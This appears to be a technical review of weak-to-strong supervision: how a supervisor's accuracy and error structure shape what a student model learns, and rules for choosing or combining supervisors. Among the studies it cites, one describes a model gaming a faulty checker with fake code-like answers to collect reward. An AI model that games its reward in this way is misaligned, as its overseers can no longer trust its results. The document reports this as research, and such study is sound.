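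Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what makes an error learnable. He trained language models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. He then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they all followed one false rule, so it had no preference for the truth in the second case.

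Krestnikov made a cleaner comparison with larger models by keeping the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changing how one was chosen for the training text. When the choice was random, a model of 474 million parameters scored 54.9%. When the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined the choice, the score fell to 43.4%. The pattern held up to 3 billion parameters. This does not prove that the models came to favour the false answers, since they still gave the correct solution more probability than the wrong one the rule selected. The two training sets also contained different problems. But the result fits the idea that errors do more harm when a model can predict them from the question.

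Similar results come from reinforcement learning, where a checker marks the model's own answers right or wrong instead of giving it labels to copy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. If the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones at the same random rate e, the learning signal shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size. One model in the review still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips.

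Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic problems using a checker with deliberately chosen faults. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed final performance. When the checker accepted every answer that contained the word "python", a model learned to write code-like text with a made-up result and ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a faultless checker. Some systematic errors did little damage, however. When the checker rejected right answers in one format, the models learned to avoid that format and recovered. These results apply only partly to supervisors, because a student that trains on fixed labels cannot try out answers to find and exploit its supervisor's errors.

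### Gains without any knowledge passing

A student can also improve under a noisy supervisor without learning anything from it. In a reinforcement learning study that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards, given regardless of whether the answer was right, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

The rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from what the model could already do. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test questions. When given 60% of the text of each question, it completed 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards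 helped the Qwen model but did little for the Llama model or made it worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings on when random rewards help as conflicting.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) went further by replacing the questions with random tokens and deciding the rewards by coin toss. The training could still bring out mathematical ability when an instruction to solve a maths problem surrounded the random tokens. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

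Noise can also act as regularization by stopping a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. This seems to happen more with noise in the questions than in the labels. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), typing errors in the training text mostly improved accuracy a little, while wrong labels did the most damage of the kinds of noise tested.

Such effects make it hard to interpret some published results. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tried to train an unwanted behaviour out of an 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing some of the training labels with those of a weaker model of the same size increased the reduction in that behaviour from 19.5% to 39.0%. Using labels from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model instead lowered the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. The paper suggests that the weaker model's labels provided "beneficial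 diversity", but also that they may simply have suited the model being trained better. Adding the same amount of random noise to the original labels would have shown whether the weaker model contributed anything more than noise.

### Tests that tell noise from knowledge

**Matched random noise.** This control can help with the original choice between Supervisor A, which is 80% accurate, and Supervisor B, which is 74% accurate. To bring A down to B's accuracy, flip a share

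(A's accuracy − B's accuracy) / (2 × A's accuracy − 1)

of its labels, which is 10% here. The flips lower A's error consistency with the student from 0.63 to 0.46, while B's is 0.08. They also leave A with about 10 corrections of the student's mistakes, and B has 17. So B is not just a noisier version of A.

B could still be a noisy version of a better supervisor. Flipping 26% of the true labels would produce a supervisor with B's accuracy, a k of 0, and 18 or 19 corrections, which is very close to B's results. If B were like that, the student would learn nearly everything from enough of its labels. But B would have the same scores if it were consistently wrong about topics unrelated to the student's mistakes, and then the student might copy most of its errors.

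Training the student separately on labels from A, from A with added noise, and from B would help show whether B's difference from A is useful. If B's student does no better than the student of the noisy A, the difference isn't useful. If it does better, the difference is useful, but B is worth choosing only if its student also beats the student of A without added noise. Repeating the comparison with more labels would also help, because more labels reduce the damage from random errors but not from systematic ones. Nobody seems to have run this control on supervisors chosen for their low similarity.

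A trained supervisor usually gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, even if that answer was an accident of training. To find out which answers are accidents, the developer has to retrain the supervisor with a new random seed, and preferably on new examples, and check which answers recur. In the matched example, a second version of the noisy supervisor with fresh flips would repeat about 7 of the 11 corrections and only 3 of the 15 new errors. The chemistry supervisor would repeat all of its corrections and new errors if its answers reflect stable knowledge and stable mistakes.

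A majority vote among three versions shows the same thing. It would raise the noisy supervisor's accuracy from 71% to 78% and its k from 0.34 to 0.49, but would not change the chemistry supervisor's scores.

Even good models vary considerably between training runs. When Khan and Misri retrained their model on the same clean data with a different random seed, its accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, but 9.5% of its answers changed. A small difference in which questions two supervisors get right may therefore be random noise.

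Answers that a supervisor repeats across training runs can still be wrong, and unlabelled data cannot show whether they are. Li and Cai constructed two situations with identical questions and supervisor answers but different correct answers. The student ends up worse than its supervisor in one and better in the other. Errors also don't have to be repeatable to be learnable. A student that shares the features behind a supervisor's accidental error may copy it, even though the supervisor would not have made it in another training run.

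With trusted labels, a developer can check which subjects a supervisor's corrections fall in. In the example, 11 of the student's 25 mistakes are about chemistry. If 11 corrections fell on the student's mistakes at random, about 5 would be on chemistry questions, and the chance of all 11 being on chemistry questions is about one in 4.5 million. Real differences will be smaller, and if the developer checks twenty subjects, one may well stand out by luck. The developer should therefore identify a promising subject on one set of questions and confirm it on another.

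On tasks with many options, wrong answers can show whether errors are random or systematic, because random errors spread across the options while systematic ones concentrate on the same few. Khan and Misri had a second model label their test questions. It disagreed with the original label in 33 cases, and in 16 of those it chose the option that their own models most often confused with that label. Purely random errors would rarely have matched that option so often.

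The same breakdown is useful after training. If the student has learned chemistry from the chemistry supervisor, it should improve mainly on new chemistry questions. An equal improvement in subjects where the supervisor is no more accurate than the student would suggest elicitation or regularization. Training another copy of the student on its own original answers would show how much of the improvement happens without a supervisor. Gupta and Joshi recommend similar precautions for reinforcement learning, including comparing against random rewards, reporting results for each category of question, and testing more than one family of models.

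## Choosing a supervisor from measurements

These checks help to explain how one supervisor differs from the student. A developer with several candidates also needs a rule that turns measurements into a choice. The possible rules differ in what they require:

| Rule | Trusted labels | Students to train |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the models' features | None | None |
| Subtract misfit from supervisor error | To measure the supervisors' errors | One per candidate |
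| Compare the models' mistakes | To measure accuracy and overlap | None |
| Test the trained students | To score the students | One per candidate |

### Comparing features without labels

In February 2025, Xue and colleagues proposed a score that estimates how much the student could learn that the supervisor cannot. Computing it requires only unlabelled examples and access to both models' internal features.

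The score comes from a theorem about linear models and squared loss. The supervisor trains a last layer on its frozen features with true labels. It then labels fresh examples for the student, which also trains only a last layer. The theorem compares this student with the ceiling model. With enough data, the average squared gap between their predictions is approximately

gap = ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖²

Here y is the list of true labels, and ‖ ‖² is again an average of squares. P_w keeps the part of the labels that the supervisor's features can express. I leaves the labels unchanged, so (I − P_w)y is the part that the supervisor's features cannot express. P_s keeps as much of that part as the student's features can express. The student therefore falls short of its ceiling by the part of the true labels that it could have learned but its supervisor could not express.

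To calculate these matrices, take n examples and record a model's features for each. For every pair of examples, multiply the matching features and add up the products, which gives an n-by-n table K. Then

P = (K/n) (K/n + βI)⁻¹

where β stands for how strongly training holds the weights back. If the features vary with strength λ in some direction, P keeps a share λ/(λ + β) of it. With β = 0.1, that is 91% at strength 1, 50% at strength 0.1 and 9% at strength 0.01. The rows and columns of K are examples, so the two models can have different numbers of features. This avoids the random matching that spoiled the overlap measurements for CLIP and the ResNets.

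Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a toy case. The truth y is a random number with variance 1, and the student's main feature is y itself. The supervisor's main feature is 60% signal and 40% noise by variance. Both models also have many faint features that contain only noise. The supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y plus noise with a variance of 0.24. Its error is 0.40, of which 0.4² = 0.16 comes from predicting 40% too little and 0.24 comes from the noise. The student learns the shortfall, which it can represent, but filters out the noise, so its error is 0.16.

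This student fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the errors. It memorizes individual examples using the faint features, which have almost no effect on new examples. A student that reproduces its supervisor's labels in training therefore doesn't always repeat the supervisor's errors on new examples. The toy case does not favour less accurate supervisors, though, because a supervisor with a cleaner feature would be more accurate and would also produce a better student.

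The theorem contains the true labels, which the developer doesn't have. Xue and colleagues replaced them with the worst case over all possible labels:

1. Run the student and each candidate supervisor on the same unlabelled examples and record their features.
2. Drop the directions in which the features hardly vary, and calculate P_s and each P_w.
3. For each candidate, find the largest value of ‖P_s (I − P_w) v‖ for any list of labels v with ‖v‖ = 1.
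4. Choose the candidate with the lowest value.

A score near 0 means the supervisor can express every task the student can. A score near 1 means there is some task that the student could learn almost completely but the supervisor could barely express.

### Three tests of the score

Xue and colleagues tested the score in three settings, each with a fixed student and many supervisors.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What they trained |
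|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | Three physical properties of molecules | Last layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into lists of numbers | 22 other models of this type | Two sets of simple moral judgements | Last layer |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model |

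The score had a strong rank correlation with the student's error in all three settings, even though only the first matches the theory. The second and third used classification tasks, and the third also changed the models' features during training.

The result for Qwen-7B is slightly optimistic because Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations of settings for the score on each dataset and reported the best. A developer using a label-free rule could not identify the best combination, since that takes true labels and trained students. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6. If the scores and errors are roughly normally distributed, the score would rank two randomly chosen supervisors correctly about 71% of the time at a correlation of 0.6, and about 86% of the time at 0.9.

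The score also predicted the student's error better than the supervisor's size did. Some small supervisors that had trained for longer on molecules produced better students than larger ones, and the score reflected this. Among the smaller language models, size predicted the error poorly, while the score still predicted it well.

Xue and colleagues did not compare the score with the supervisors' own accuracy. That comparison would matter more to a developer, who has already used true labels to train the supervisors and could have kept some to test them. A more capable supervisor can usually express more, so the score may partly measure accuracy indirectly.

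One weakness of the score is that it takes the worst case over all tasks, so it ignores the task at hand. A supervisor that lacks the student's features for chemistry could get the same score as one that lacks the student's features for history, even though the first is the right choice for a history task and the second for a chemistry task.

The score also depends on gradual cut-offs. If P_s and P_w were exact projections, any student with more independent features than its supervisor would have a direction that the supervisor completely lacked, and the supervisor would score exactly 1. The ranking of small supervisors therefore depends on how β is set and which directions are dropped.

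### Covering the student's features and making different mistakes

Under this rule, better supervisors are those that cover the student's features, which is a form of similarity. In Dong and colleagues' formula, low feature overlap reduced the student's error, which seems to support the opposite choice. The two results concern different sources of supervisor error. Dong and colleagues studied supervisors that could express the task but had learned noise from a limited number of labels. Xue and colleagues assumed that the supervisor has enough labels for the noise to average out, so the remaining error comes from what its features cannot express.

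A shared feature lets the supervisor teach the part of the task which that feature carries, but it also passes on some of the supervisor's noise. In the earlier worked example, supervisor B had 200 features and 500 true labels with a noise variance of s². If B labels plenty of examples, each shared feature adds s²/299 to the student's error. Sharing a feature is worthwhile if it carries more than about s²/299 of the task's variance, provided that B misses little else. Coverage matters more than low overlap on features irrelevant to the task when the signal is strong, and less when the signal is weak and true labels are scarce.

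A supervisor can cover the student's features without sharing its mistakes. An untrained student may get many questions wrong even though its features could express the answers, and a supervisor with the same features that has learned the task will get them right. A supervisor can also have features that the student lacks, and most of its mistakes can lie in those features. Both theories favour a supervisor that can express everything in the task that the student can, and whose errors are mostly ones the student cannot represent.

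### Supervisor error minus misfit

Charikar and colleagues based a selection rule on their misfit inequality, which limits a student's error to its supervisor's error minus the misfit (the student's disagreement with its supervisor). The rule is to choose the student for which this difference is smallest. To apply it, a developer has to train one student per candidate supervisor, measure each student's misfit on unlabelled examples, and estimate each supervisor's error on trusted labels.

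They tried it with eight small transformers supervising MolBERT. The supervisors differed in the width of their layers. This table gives the results for Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, averaged over three splits of the data:

| Supervisor's width | Supervisor error minus misfit | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | **0.897** | **1.071** |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
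| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

The rule picks the best student and ranks the rest nearly correctly. Every student's error exceeds the supposed upper limit by 0.04 to 0.17, because the student cannot represent the truth exactly and trains on limited data.

On ESOL, a dataset on solubility in water, the rule also picked the best student, although several of the supposed limits were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. On FreeSolv, it picked the fourth-best student, whose error was 30% higher than the best student's.

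Simply choosing the widest supervisor would have worked at least as well. It would have picked the same student on Lipop and ESOL, and a slightly better one on FreeSolv. The published averages also allow a comparison of the full rankings, where a rank correlation of 1 means that the rule puts all eight students in the right order:

| Dataset | Supervisor error minus misfit | Supervisor's width |
|---|---|---|
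| Lipop | **0.93** | 0.76 |
| ESOL | 0.64 | **0.93** |
| FreeSolv | 0.57 | **0.93** |

These correlations are imprecise because each dataset has only eight supervisors. But they give no reason to prefer the rule over width, and comparing supervisors that differ mainly in width doesn't test the choice between A and B.

The rule can go wrong when the apprentice ignores gardens. With the original agent as supervisor, who values gardens correctly, supervisor error minus misfit is 450 − 425 = 25. With an otherwise identical agent who ignores gardens, it is 475 − 400 = 75. The apprentice's error is 75 with either supervisor, but the rule wrongly ranks the first agent higher because she values gardens correctly, which the apprentice cannot learn to do.

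The rule also saves little work, because it requires a trained student for every candidate supervisor and trusted labels to measure the supervisors' errors. A developer who has both could use the labels to measure the students' errors directly.

### What a rule based on CAPA would need

A rule based on CAPA or error consistency would not require a training run for each candidate. It would need trusted labels to measure the models' accuracies and how much their mistakes overlap. On yes-or-no questions, these measurements are enough to calculate the numbers of corrections and new errors.

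The rule would also need two learning rates, a and b, which are the shares of the corrections and the new errors that the student takes over. Leaving aside what the student would have learned from any reasonable labels,

predicted improvement = a × corrections − b × new errors

If D is the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong, and G is the supervisor's accuracy minus the student's, this equals

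[(a − b) × D + (a + b) × G] / 2

A higher supervisor accuracy always helps in this formula. Difference helps only if the student takes over corrections more readily than errors.

Supervisor A makes 9 corrections and introduces 4 new errors, while Supervisor B makes 17 corrections and introduces 18 new errors. If a is the benefit of a correction and b is the harm of a new error, B is the better choice when 17a − 18b is greater than 9a − 4b, which means a must be more than 1.75 times b.

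The average rates in Goel and colleagues' experiments give a rough estimate of the real ratio. A right answer from the supervisor raised the students' accuracy by 30 points where the ceiling model was wrong, and a wrong answer lowered it by about 25 points where the ceiling model was right. The ratio is about 1.2, which would favour A. But these figures are averages, and they compare the supervisor with the ceiling model instead of the untrained student, so they can't show which supervisor is better in a particular case.

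The weak point is that a and b depend on the supervisor. The value of b could be close to zero if the errors are random, or as high as a if they follow a simple rule, but accuracy and CAPA don't distinguish these cases. Goel and colleagues didn't test a selection rule, and nobody else seems to have tested one based on CAPA.

### Two worlds that unlabelled data cannot tell apart

Li and Cai proved that no rule can make the right choice from unlabelled data in every case. Their proof uses the two situations mentioned earlier, which look identical without true labels but require opposite choices of weights.

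Let u, z and v be three independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. The two supervisors give the labels

supervisor 1 = 2u + z + v

supervisor 2 = −2u + z − v

The student drops v, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The truth is ½u + v in the first world and −½u − v in the second.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
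| Student's error with supervisor 1 | **4.25** | 8.25 |
| Student's error with supervisor 2 | 8.25 | **4.25** |
| Student's error with an equal mixture | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 5/8 |
| Student's error with the best weights | 2 | 2 |

The questions, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are the same in both worlds, so a developer could collect unlimited unlabelled questions and train any number of students without learning which world is real. Choosing the wrong supervisor almost doubles the student's error. For mixtures, Li and Cai proved that any method without trusted labels does worse than the best weights by at least 0.25 on average in one of the two worlds. Equal weights do worse by exactly 0.25 in both, so no method has a better worst case.

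In the example, the more accurate supervisor produces the better student in each world. Supervisor 1 has an error of 3.25 in the first world and 11.25 in the second, and supervisor 2's errors are the reverse. The example therefore doesn't count against choosing by accuracy, though measuring accuracy takes trusted labels.

It also doesn't contradict the label-free score of Xue and colleagues, which relies on the extra assumption that the supervisors learned from true labels in a known way, so their labels contain information about the truth. Li and Cai studied a similar assumption, in which each supervisor's labels are a known linear function of the truth. Under mild conditions, every part of the truth can then be recovered from unlabelled data except the part that all the supervisors' training rules miss. This is enough to choose the weights for every possible truth only if all the candidate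 students make the same predictions along the missed part. Even exactly trained supervisors don't always meet this condition, and the assumed training rules cannot be checked with unlabelled data.

Li and Cai also showed that the best weights can remain unknown even when the misfit reveals the student's gain over every supervisor.

### The cost in trusted labels

The developer needs little additional information to choose. A linear student trained on a mixture of labels makes the same predictions as the same mixture of separately trained students, so with m supervisors, the choice depends only on the differences between m students. At most m − 1 of these differences, or contrasts, are independent. The developer estimates how the truth relates to a contrast by multiplying the trusted label by the difference between two students' predictions and averaging over the labelled questions.

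Li and Cai proved that weights chosen in this way satisfy

expected loss ≤ V × d / n

The loss is the student's error minus its error with the best weights, n is the number of trusted labels, and d is the number of unresolved contrasts. V is an upper limit on the average squared label for any question. If V = 1 and n = 1,000, the expected loss is at most 0.009 with ten supervisors and 0.001 with two. These limits are the same whether the student has a hundred features or a million. If the developer knows how the supervisors trained, V applies only to the part of the labels that this knowledge doesn't explain, and d can be lower and need not be a whole number.

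They also proved that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. In simulations, the loss roughly doubled each time the number of unresolved contrasts doubled, from 2 to 4 to 8.

Loss can grow more slowly with the number of candidates when one supervisor is clearly the best. Li and Cai compared this case with one in which the best choice was a mixture of all the supervisors. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 512, the loss, scaled for noise and the number of labels, rose from 0.5 to about 7 with a single best supervisor and from 1 to 511 with a mixture. A developer who only wants to pick one of many candidates may therefore need far fewer labels than one who wants the best weights for a mixture.

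Randomly chosen trusted labels can miss rare cases. If the candidates differ on a type of question that accounts for 1 in 1,000 questions, there is a 61% chance that 500 random labels include none of that type. More unlabelled data doesn't solve this problem.

Like Li and Cai's other results, these apply only to linear learners. Fine-tuning a whole language model breaks the assumption that mixing labels is the same as mixing students. But a developer can still train a student on each candidate's labels and compare the students.

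### Testing the students directly

A direct trial measures the student's final accuracy, so it doesn't depend on any theory about which errors the student inherits. The developer trains one copy of the student on each candidate's labels, with the same questions and settings, and tests all the copies on the same trusted labels.

Suppose that one student is right on 82% of questions and another on 80%, and that exactly one of them is right on 10% of questions. The first student must then be the only one right on 6% and the second on 4%. Per question, the variance of the difference is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so with n trusted labels the standard error is √(0.0996/n). The two-point difference equals two standard errors when

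n = 4 × 0.0996 / 0.02² = 996

That is about 1,000 labels if both students are tested on the same questions. Separate sets would need about 3,100 questions each.

With 1,000 labels, the better student comes out ahead about 98% of the time. A developer who will simply take whichever student scores higher can make do with less. With 250 labels, the choice is right about 84% of the time. The cost depends mostly on the size of the difference:

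| Difference in accuracy | Questions on which only one student is right | Labels for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 76 |
| 2 points | 20% | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 point | 10% | 4,000 |

On yes-or-no tasks, the developer can do without most of these labels. Only questions on which the students disagree help show which one is better, and the developer can find those questions without true labels. In the example, the students disagree on about 100 of 1,000 questions, and the better one is right on 60% of those. Labelling only these 100 helps the developer choose as much as labelling all 1,000 would. Measuring either student's overall accuracy still requires labelling a random sample.

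Training is partly random. In some experiments with retrained models, two copies of a student trained on the same labels disagreed on about 10% of questions. If this randomness moves each student's accuracy by one point, the difference between two single runs varies by about 1.4 points, however many trusted labels the developer uses to test them. The developer therefore needs several runs per candidate to measure small differences.

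Training every candidate's student in full can take a lot of compute. A developer could run the trial with fewer supervisor labels or a smaller student, but this may change the candidates' ranking. In the worked example from *Discrepancies are Virtue*, B's student was better with 5,000 supervisor labels but worse with 200. A smaller student may also filter out different errors than the full-size student would.

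The trusted labels also have to cover the questions that matter. When a student is more capable than its reviewers, the reviewers may be able to label only the easier questions reliably, and the supervisor that does best on those may not be the best on the harder ones.

### When to train on the trusted labels instead

A developer could also use the trusted labels to train the student. Li and Cai compared the two uses for linear students with normally distributed data. Choosing weights for the supervisors gives an error above the floor of

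R + (σ² + R) × k / (n − k − 1)

and training on the n trusted labels alone gives at least

σ² × d_eff / n

R is the error above the floor that remains with the best weights, σ² is the noise variance of the trusted labels, and k is the number of independent contrasts. The effective dimension d_eff is roughly the number of feature directions the student has to learn for the task.

Suppose that σ² = 1, R = 0.2 and d_eff = 500, with two supervisors (k = 1). With 1,000 trusted labels, choosing weights gives an error of about 0.20, while training on the labels alone gives at least 0.50. With 5,000 labels, choosing weights still gives about 0.20, but the lower limit for direct training falls to 0.10. That limit equals the error from choosing weights at about 2,500 labels. This calculation keeps d_eff fixed, although it grows somewhat with more labels. Direct training needs many more labels than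 choosing between supervisors, but it can keep reducing the student's error below R, which choosing between supervisors cannot. The developer cannot calculate the crossover exactly because R isn't known in advance.

With language models, if two candidates' students would differ by two points in accuracy, picking a supervisor at random loses one point on average, so a trial can gain at most one point on average. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, students trained on about 5,000 true labels were 3.8 points more accurate than students trained on a supervisor's labels. A thousand true labels might well improve a student by more than one point, so when the candidates are nearly equal, the labels are probably more useful for training than for comparing the candidates. When the candidates may differ by ten points, comparing them on fewer than a hundred labels can prevent a large loss of accuracy.

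After the trial, the developer can reuse the same trusted labels to train the winning student further. This leaves no fresh labels for measuring the student's final accuracy, so the developer should keep some back if that measurement matters. Li and Cai's comparison does not cover using the same labels for both the trial and further training.

Trusted labels might also help a developer choose individual answers rather than whole supervisors. *Trust Functions* (2026) introduced small networks that predict from a supervisor's internal features whether each of its labels is correct. The student trains only on the labels predicted to be correct. Across several domains, students trained this way often matched students trained on true labels and sometimes did better. Part of the benefit came from selecting easier examples, not just from removing wrong labels.

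Filtering could change the choice between A and B. If a filter removed most wrong labels and kept most right ones, B's 18 new errors would matter much less, and its 17 corrections would help more than A's 9. But a filter that mainly keeps easy examples might also discard the corrections, because those are on questions the student gets wrong. *Trust Functions* leaves training with several supervisors to future work.

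## Training supervisors to differ

A developer can train new supervisors to make different mistakes instead of choosing among existing ones. The developer can do this by changing the examples the supervisors learn from, the part of the model they use, or the pretrained model they start from.

A single supervisor should differ from the student so that it can correct mistakes the student would otherwise make. Supervisors that label the same questions as a committee should also differ from one another, so that they can outvote one another's mistakes. A committee can have one kind of difference without the other. Three copies of Supervisor B would all differ from the student but make nearly the same mistakes, so together they would be hardly better than B alone. Three supervisors can also differ a lot from one another and still all miss the chemistry questions that the student misses.

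### What a committee gains

Suppose that M supervisors each have a mean squared error of v, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The average of their labels then has an error of about

v × [r + (1 − r)/M]

Adding supervisors shrinks only the second term, so the error never falls below r × v.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this correlation among three models from different developers on 568 forecasting questions. It averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, averaging three forecasts lowers the squared error by 15% if r is 0.77 and by 53% if r is 0.2.

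A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

### When one more supervisor helps the student

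These figures concern the committee's own errors, but a student filters some errors out. Li and Cai proved exactly when an extra supervisor can help a linear student with squared error. Take the best mixture of the current supervisors and call its inherited error x. Call the new supervisor's inherited error h. Adding the new supervisor helps if and only if

average of x × h < average of x²

If the new supervisor gets a small share t of the weight, the inherited error changes from x to (1 − t)x + th. Its mean square changes by about −2t × (average of x² − average of x × h), so it falls only if the average of x² is greater than the average of x × h.

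The apprentice who values houses by size can serve as an example. His current agent overprices large houses by 10 (in thousands of pounds), and half the houses are large. He could also learn from one of two other agents:

| | Error on small houses | Error on large houses | Mean squared inherited error | Average product with the current error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 0 | +10 | 50 | 50 |
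| Near-copy | 0 | +11 | 60.5 | 55 |
| Specialist in large houses | +20 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The near-copy fails the test because 55 is more than 50. Giving her any weight makes the apprentice overprice large houses even more. The specialist passes, although her squared error is more than three times the near-copy's. If the specialist gets 20% of the weight, the apprentice overprices small houses by 4 and large ones by 8, and his squared error falls from 50 to 40.

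But the specialist helps only if her weight is below 40%. If both agents counted equally, the apprentice's error would rise to 62.5. A weak specialist can therefore pass the test and still make a committee worse if every member has an equal vote.

In terms of correlation, a new supervisor with four times the squared inherited error of the current mixture helps if the correlation between the two errors is below 0.5. An equally good one helps unless its errors are identical, and a near-copy that makes the same mistakes smaller always helps. (The condition rules out negative weights. With 11 times the current agent's valuation minus 10 times the near-copy's, the shared mistake would cancel exactly, but any accidental error in either valuation would become at least ten times as large.)

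Testing whether a new supervisor makes the combined labels more accurate can give the wrong answer about whether to add it. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the current supervisor has one unit of inherited error and one of filtered error. The new supervisor has four units of error, all filtered and in the same direction as the current supervisor's filtered error. Putting any weight on the new supervisor makes the labels less accurate, but the student's error falls as that weight increases, reaching zero when the new supervisor has all the weight.

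A developer can check the condition without measuring inherited error directly. The developer trains one student on the current mixture and another on the new supervisor's labels, then uses the two students' errors on trusted labels as x and h. This substitution works because the floor adds the same amount to both sides of the condition.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives some evidence that a model's value to a committee depends on more than its accuracy, though the paper didn't test this with a student model. It trained a formula to combine the forecasts of 15 models. The size of the weight the formula gave each model had a rank correlation of 0.48 with how independent the model's errors were, and of −0.08 with its accuracy ranking. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance.

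### Resampled data, features and layers

The early experiments with several supervisors date from 2024. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) tried several ways of making supervisors differ. Small and medium GPT-2 models supervised larger GPT-2 students, and the task was to judge whether an answer to a science question was right.

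Sang and colleagues began with bagging, which trains each supervisor on a different sample of the same data and then combines their answers. As the samples grew from 4,000 to 7,000 of the 10,000 training examples, the combined answers became more accurate. Beyond 7,000 the improvement slowed and sometimes reversed, which they attribute to the supervisors becoming too alike. Two random samples of 4,000 have about 40% of their examples in common, compared with 70% for two samples of 7,000.

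The best committees used bootstrap samples, which draw 10,000 examples with replacement and so contain about 6,300 different ones. Accuracy levelled off after about ten supervisors.

The drawback of bagging is that each supervisor trains on fewer examples. Bagging makes the supervisors differ in the mistakes that depend on the sample, but every copy keeps the mistakes that come from the pretrained model. Changing only the random seed doesn't make supervisors very different either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice as a judge of other models' answers. The two copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second copy to a panel was equivalent to adding only 0.11 of an independent judge.

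Sang and colleagues also trained supervisors on random subsets of a model's features. Using only 10% of the features clearly hurt the committee, while with larger shares the supervisors performed almost alike. Another method trained each supervisor on a different internal layer of one model, and that committee did best with 13 layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Supervision | Labels | GPT-2 medium as student | GPT-2 large as student | GPT-2 XL as student |
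|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small model | 66.1 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| 17 small models, bootstrap | 68.9 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| One medium model | 69.4 | – | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| 7 medium models, bootstrap | 71.4 | – | **72.7** | **73.8** |
| 13 layers of a medium model | **71.9** | – | 72.1 | 73.1 |

Larger students gained less from better supervision. Combining 17 small models made the labels 2.8 points more accurate, but the three students, from smallest to largest, improved by 1.9, 1.2 and 0 points. Sang and colleagues suggest that the gap between supervisor and student had become too wide. The 2.8-point gain may also be partly luck, because a single small model scored 68.5% in another of their experiments with the same set-up.

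Combining layers gave slightly more accurate labels than bootstrapping but slightly worse students. Sang and colleagues think the bootstrapped supervisors were more diverse. But they also credit diversity among the layers for the layer committee's accuracy, and they report no measurements of diversity for either method. The students' scores differ by 12 and 14 questions out of 2,000, so chance could explain the gap.

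### Specialists in separate domains

The same month, Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, gave each supervisor its own specialty. Their main test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which they divided evenly among two, four or eight specialists. Every supervisor was a single layer trained on the same features from AlexNet, a 2012 image network. This limited the supervisors' capability, since a specialist could concentrate on fewer classes but could not use better features. The student was a final layer trained on top of DINOv2, a much stronger image model.

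Specializing this narrowly costs a great deal of accuracy. A specialist in 125 classes is wrong about every picture from the other 875, so it can be right on at most 12.5% of ImageNet. It would be useless as the only supervisor. In a committee, the difficulty is to decide which specialist should label which picture, and Liu and Alahi used the student for this:

1. Train the student on labels from a generalist supervisor.
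2. For each new picture, use the label from the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current answer.
3. Train a separate copy of the student on each specialist's labels. Drop a label if that copy disagrees with the specialist or with the main student. An answer among the top three classes counts as agreement.
4. Train the student on the remaining labels, then repeat with a larger set of narrower specialists.

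With a perfect choice of specialist for every picture, label accuracy rose by more than 5 points each time the number of specialists doubled. The student's choices achieved about two thirds of that gain. Eight specialists with filtering improved PGR by more than 15% over the generalist alone. On DomainNet, which has pictures in six styles, including sketches and paintings, six specialists improved PGR by 17% when they gave firm labels and by 14% when they gave probabilities.

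Some of this gain probably comes from knowing which 125 classes contain the answer, rather than from the specialists' training. The student supplies that knowledge here, and it would help a generalist too. Giving the generalist the same information would show how much specialization adds.

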